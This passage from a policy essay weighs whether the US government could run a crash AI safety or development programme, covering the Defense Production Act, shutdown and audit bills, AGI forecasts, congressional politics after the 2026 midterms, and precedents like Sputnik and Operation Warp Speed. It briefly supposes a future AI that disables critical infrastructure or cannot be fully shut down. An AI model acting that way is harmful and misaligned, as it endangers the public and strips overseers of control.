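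For a safety programme, the Act's most useful provisions concern information and cooperation. In an October 2023 order, President Biden used it to require developers to report on very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. That defence could matter a lot, since Kahn (2026) reports in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said developers may need an antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Thayer dismisses the request as dubious and thinks the White House accord made it unnecessary. A sponsored agreement to share safety research would at least be narrower than a general exemption.

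Stronger powers would require new laws. Crowell & Moring describe several bills:

- The FRONTIER Act would require audits and reports of incidents. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".
- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep the ability to shut down their systems. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
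- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.

These bills would give the government ways to stop companies or find out what they are doing. None of them would set up a large research programme, though the reports and audits would help one.

### Time

The Manhattan Project exploded its first bomb 37 months after the Army created the Engineer District. An AI programme would probably start more slowly. If Congress paid for it through the ordinary budget for fiscal year 2028, the money would arrive in October 2027, and three years of work would end in late 2030.

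Some forecasters expect very capable AI long before then. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that one or two more years of the present trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He added that Congress can take several years to act. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks recent evidence suggests that AI could fully automate AI research as early as 2027. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected weak AGI in 2028 and the first fully general system in October 2032.

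The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects a much longer wait, with a median date of 2050 if AGI arrives this century at all. The panel's definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical job. The institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert underestimates progress. Even a programme as fast as the Manhattan Project might finish too late if Amodei is right, but if the panel is right, a government has time to train a generation of researchers and doesn't need a crash programme.

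The buildings could go up quickly. The Manhattan Project built its first full-scale reactor at Hanford in about a year, and xAI built the first Colossus in just over four months. Large power stations take longer. Berg and Ho cite an earlier Epoch finding that plants of more than three gigawatts have usually taken around five years to build, though they expect government backing to shorten that.

Reorganising the companies could also take a long time. Staff would have to move or get clearances, and owners would go to court. If merging the companies' research delayed work by a year, it would cancel the year Berg and Ho expect the government to gain from pooling computers.

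A safety programme's deadline depends largely on what the companies do, so a law that slowed them down would give the programme more time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for such a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that they include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. It would take twelve 90-day waits to give a three-year programme time to finish. Anthropic also said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", so his plan would help a safety programme only a little unless Congress made the waits much longer.

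### Politics

President Trump does not want to slow AI down. According to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, he recently wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's term for AI, and that only foolish leaders would refuse the riches it brings.

Trump's main response to the Hugging Face attack was the accord of 29 September 2026, which he signed at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report, says the accord is voluntary and relies mostly on measures such as internal and external audits, though it leaves room for later regulation. Trump calls this approach "self-policing". Thayer defends it because an agreement with the industry takes effect much sooner than rules that an agency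 spends years writing. That is a fair point, but a company can leave a voluntary agreement just as quickly.

Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Appointing a leader is easier than setting up a programme like the Manhattan Project, which had a budget, laboratories, factories and a technical goal. Congress would have to fund anything similar.

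Democrats will soon take control of Congress, having won both chambers in the elections of 3 November (Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate*). They gained nine Senate seats, their best midterm result in that chamber since 1958, and will hold 56 of the 100 (KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*). By 1 December they had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, Lau and colleagues report. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice.

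The Democrats' new majorities are large, but they can't override a veto alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats must find four Republicans. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Democrats also disagree among themselves. National Law Review describes proposals ranging from government safety standards to federal charters for AI companies, like those for banks.

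Wiblin thinks a few popular measures, such as better protection of model weights and tighter controls on chip exports, might still win 70 or more votes in the Senate. Democrats could also attach AI provisions to laws that a president is reluctant to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin would use this tactic to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation properly. This is probably the most realistic way to start a safety programme under Trump, though it would begin with a small agency rather than a Manhattan Project.

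Congress could gather information without the president's signature. It can make executives testify under oath about incidents, training runs and unpublished safety tests. Senior House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review. Such information would help safety researchers, though members of Congress can't run experiments themselves.

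Few politicians who fear AI are asking for a research programme. On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency and demanded a pause (Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026)). Irreplaceable, a new group modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, has started a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier AI development. Some Democrats want audits, liability and compulsory reporting instead. A safety programme could fit with any of these policies. Even a pause would need researchers to find out when it was safe to end it. But the programme's supporters still have to persuade politicians to pay for it.

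A development programme has the opposite difficulty. Trump supports the goal, but he may see no reason for the government to take over from companies already pursuing it. A Democratic Congress whose voters are worried about AI is unlikely to pay for a race. The Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure depends on a simple majority in the Senate, which Republicans lose on 3 January. Thayer's proposal suggests that some of Trump's allies would prefer a second voluntary accord, under which developers would use at least three-quarters of their computing to serve customers, and a Genesis Mission that concentrates on curing cancer.

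### Would an Apollo programme be easier?

Chessen and Martell think an American AGI programme should copy Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project. Apollo was a public, civilian programme that trained people and developed technology for wider use, whereas the Army built the bomb in secret for a single purpose. They argue that AGI would be useful in so many fields that a country would gain more from applying it widely than from inventing it first. They want the programme to spread AI through the economy, fund neglected kinds of research, improve safety, collect data, expand the energy supply and use diplomacy to avoid a military race with China.

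They also think secrecy would reduce public trust in the programme. By their count, nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, but people associated it with weapons and radiation, and it spread slowly. They doubt that the United States would win a construction race anyway, because China is expanding its electricity generation five times as fast.

An open civilian programme would solve some of the practical problems. It could employ more foreign researchers, publish much of its work and recruit people who would never join a weapons project. A safety programme would benefit even more from this openness, because less of its work would need to be secret.

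But Chessen and Martell's version has half a dozen aims where Apollo had a single concrete goal, so it would look more like the energy research that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s. Apollo was also part of a race with the Soviet Union, even though it was peaceful and public. Describing an AGI programme as science might not reassure China if the same model could run cyberattacks.

### What has made governments mobilise before

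The United States began its largest technical programmes during a war or after a visible shock. It was already at war when the Army took over the bomb project. Congress created NASA less than ten months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961.

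Operation Warp Speed, which Trump's first administration started in May 2020, may be the best recent precedent. The government paid companies to develop Covid-19 vaccines and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether they would work. Regulators had authorised two vaccines by December. So Trump has backed a crash programme before, when voters could see the danger. But the scientists could also build on years of vaccine research and run trials to find out whether a vaccine worked. A safety programme has no equivalent for superintelligence.

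The Hugging Face attack was a visible shock that led to the accord, several bills and a great deal of campaigning, but no programme. Wiblin guesses that changing Trump's mind or winning enough votes to override him would take another event at least as shocking, such as an AI disabling critical infrastructure or one that can't be fully shut down.

People would also have to agree that AI was responsible, which is easier to dispute than whether Sputnik was in orbit. Outages in November affected Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, among others, and Sanders said such disruptions could be the start of catastrophic breakdowns. According to Giella, the administration investigated and insists that the incidents were not linked.

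The type of shock would affect which programme people demanded. A Chinese breakthrough would be closest to Sputnik, and might persuade a Democratic Congress to give the president money and power over the companies. A development programme could then begin quickly, limited mainly by the supply of chips and electricity. An accident caused by an American model would be more likely to increase support for restrictions. Wiblin expects the slogan after such an event to be "ban superintelligence", which is easier to explain than a research budget.

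Wiblin wants people to draft good legislation before the next shock, because politicians may then have only days or weeks to choose a plan. A safety programme would also need to prepare its staff in advance. Congress could approve $10 billion within weeks of a disaster, but the researchers supervising the first few thousand recruits would need to have begun training years earlier.
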